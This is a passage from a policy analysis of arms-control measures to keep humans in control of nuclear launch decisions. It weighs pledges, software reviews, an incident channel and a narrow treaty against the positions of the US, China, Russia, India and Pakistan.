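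**Fail-safe reviews.** Each state would search its own forces for any way software could launch a weapon without people, and would give the others a confidential summary. In the same annex, Christopher Park suggests that a state that cannot share the details of its defensive biological research can still explain who oversees it. In its nuclear summary, a state could likewise name the offices that examined the software and say whether they had the power to stop its use.

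An incident channel would let duty officers send a few messages that leaders had approved in advance. The parties should agree to keep it open even if they suspend everything else, since they would need it most during a dispute.

**A narrow treaty** would contain only the prohibition that is easiest to check: no party may have a nuclear weapon that can launch without people acting by hand. Inspectors would test the switches and circuits that prevent such a launch. Limits on software that gives warnings or advice would stay voluntary.

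Reviewers would use the definition to decide what to look for, and negotiators would learn from the reviews where manual barriers already exist. A state accused of cheating could use the channel to respond quickly. If a legislature rejected the treaty, the pledges and reviews would continue.

Several disclosures can also persuade where one does not. In the earlier illustration, a single disclosure lowered a state's estimate that its rival was cheating from 30% to 16%. A second one with the same odds would lower it to

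(0.16 × 0.4) / (0.16 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.9) = 0.064 / 0.82 = 8%.

This holds only if a cheating state finds the second disclosure as hard to fake as the first. But the office that faked a review summary could probably fake a reassuring incident report too, so the real figure would be between 8% and 16%.

The package would not give leaders more time, because it would still allow launch on warning. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation. That would do more for human judgement than any of the package's five parts, but some of those states would find it much harder to accept.

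### The United States and China

The United States and China could probably agree on the pledge, since they already agreed to the sentence from Lima. They should also be able to agree on a definition limited to the launch, because neither country is known to have or want an automatic trigger.

The exchange of review summaries would fail first. China rejects uniform standards of transparency. Bidgood and Revill find that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, and China's forces are still changing quickly as it adds silos and warning systems. A government that found faults in a new system would also be reluctant to disclose that it had checked for them.

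The failure might not be permanent. Zhao points out that China still resists a formal agreement with the United States on announcing missile launches but now gives such notices case by case. Review summaries might begin just as irregularly. The United States could send its own for a few years without receiving a reply.

The incident channel would be the next weak point, because Chinese officers may not be free to answer without approval from above.

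The treaty would be easier to conclude if negotiators kept it separate from limits on launcher numbers. Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear weapon states first freeze their long-range launchers, which he thinks would improve conditions for talks on AI. By his count, China has about 550, including empty silos, and the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800. A freeze would be fairly easy to monitor, but linking it to the treaty would give China a reason to refuse both.

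### Russia

With Russia, the package would probably fail over the definition of human control. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", as Su and colleagues report. He was describing the state of the technology, which could change, and made no promise about the future. Russia might still publish a general statement on human control, but it would then have to agree on what the statement meant for Perimeter, the semi-automatic system it inherited from the Soviet Union.

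If the definition accepted an officer who must transmit the launch order once certain conditions are met, Russia could join without changing its system, and critics would call the pledge empty. If it required the officer to have independent evidence and the freedom to refuse, Russia might have to redesign the system or give up some of the secrecy that protects it.

A Russian promise shows what happens when the parties have not agreed on scope. In 2019 Russia said it would not deploy ground-based intermediate-range missiles until American ones appeared in the same region. NATO governments replied that Russia had already deployed such a missile, the 9M729, and Russia said its range was too short to count. The two sides never agreed on whether the promise restrained anything. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to the UNIDIR study by Bidgood and Revill, thinks the promise somewhat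 slowed the arms race in Europe before Russia ended it in August 2025, but he notes that Russia may instead have lacked the industrial capacity to deploy more missiles.

A compromise on Perimeter might be possible. The definition could accept a reserve command post if no sensor can trigger the command missiles directly and at least two officers have to act, each of whom may refuse. Russia could state that Perimeter meets these conditions without showing anyone the post. The statement would be hard to check, but it would rule out the fully automatic mode.

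Other parts of the package are more developed with Russia than with China. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already connect Moscow and Washington. Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that both countries seemed to be informally observing New START's limits after the treaty expired. Such informal restraint is easier to sustain for launchers than for the operating rules of a command bunker.

### India and Pakistan

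A ballistic missile could travel between many Indian and Pakistani cities in roughly five to ten minutes, so the incident channel would be the first part to fail. Before the missile landed, an officer would have to notice a fault, find out what had happened, reach the other side and be believed. India took two days to acknowledge its accidental launch of 2022. The two countries could still use a faster channel to explain a false alarm that had ended, or a fault that someone noticed before any launch.

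The pledges look more durable. India and Pakistan both stopped nuclear testing after 1998 through separate national moratoria, which have outlasted several crises without any treaty between them. India reaffirmed its moratorium in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar who also wrote for the UNIDIR annex, says such steps create "pockets of predictability" and buy time, though they may not lead to negotiated agreements. Matching pledges on human control could serve the same purpose.

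Because the channel is so weak, a physical barrier would be worth more between India and Pakistan than between distant rivals. Outside analysts have long believed that both countries keep many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. People would then have to attach those warheads by hand before launching them, which takes time and may be visible. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, so it could present the barrier as its own idea.

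New weapons are making that barrier harder to keep. India now has missiles in sealed canisters, which suit pre-fitted warheads, and submarines that must carry complete weapons on patrol. Pakistan has developed a short-range missile for quick use against an invading army. India also plans for war with China, and would resist a rule that slowed its response unless China accepted it too.

### Do voluntary measures lead to law or replace it?

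One reason to start with voluntary measures is speed. The Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's 1991 speech, so if he had insisted on a treaty, he would have lost his negotiating partner. Voluntary steps can also prepare the way for law, as Nixon's renunciation did within two and a half years. Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network's commentary that confidence-building measures can proceed alongside treaty talks and establish practices that a later agreement could build on.

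A newer example has followed the same path but has not got far. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that year, and in 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version. But Russia and China, the states that matter most for a treaty, responded negatively to the American commitment and still have not joined it.

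Critics reply that a voluntary measure can reduce the pressure on governments to accept anything stronger. A president who has already promised human control, for example, can tell a legislature that no law is needed. More than 30 years after the voluntary cuts of 1991, there is still no treaty on tactical nuclear weapons. Kimball observes that the United States and its allies favoured voluntary guidelines on military AI while the major military powers generally resisted binding ones, and he considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them.

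The historical cases suggest that much depends on whether negotiators have a forum and a draft text. Britain had submitted its draft on biological weapons three months before Nixon's announcement, and a conference in Geneva was already discussing it. Negotiators of the test ban could build on decades of earlier proposals. In 1991 nobody had a draft treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, and Russia came to value these weapons more as its conventional forces declined. Three cases cannot establish a rule, as Bidgood and Revill warn about their own study. But these cases support publishing a draft of the launch treaty with the first pledges and setting a date for the first negotiating session.

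Rushing a treaty is also risky. The superpowers finished the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because they were more interested in nuclear talks, and they left out any means of verifying compliance. If governments hurry a launch treaty through to claim a success, it could also lack verification. To avoid this, the parties could sign early but delay ratification until inspectors had tested the verification method on a few launchers.

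### Does a ban on machine launch distract from AI advice?

Almost no government says it wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces are already using AI to interpret information. Kimball reports that in March 2026 Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to analyse vast streams of data. A ban on launches by machines would not restrict this use. Leaders might sign the ban, announce that humans remain in control and lose interest in the harder problem of how AI interprets information. The ban would also not prevent a launch that a president approved because of a false assessment, since people would still carry out the order.

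Supporters of a narrow ban can answer that the danger is real. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, and the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a threat to launch automatically could be useful for coercion. If so, a government might want such a machine later, even though few do now, and it is easier to ban a weapon before anyone depends on it. A modest treaty would also give rivals their first experience of inspecting any part of each other's command systems. Negotiators who insisted on covering advice as well might get nothing, because nobody knows how to verify compliance with that part.

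Both sides can find support in the treatment of chemical weapons after 1969. Separating them from biological weapons made the Biological Weapons Convention possible, but it also let the United States keep its chemical arsenal, which it valued more than its biological weapons. However, the convention obliges its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, with inspectors and much stronger verification.

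A launch treaty could include a similar duty to negotiate on AI in warning and advice, which would make it harder for a government to claim that the ban is enough. Agreement on chemical weapons took almost 21 years, which would be far too slow for software. The treaty should therefore set a date for the first meeting and require yearly reports until the parties reach an agreement. Even with a deadline, a government that benefits from faster assessment could attend every meeting and agree to nothing. The launch ban could therefore still distract from the need for limits on warning and advice, but refusing the ban would not remove that risk, because the same government would have no more reason to accept limits on advice without it.
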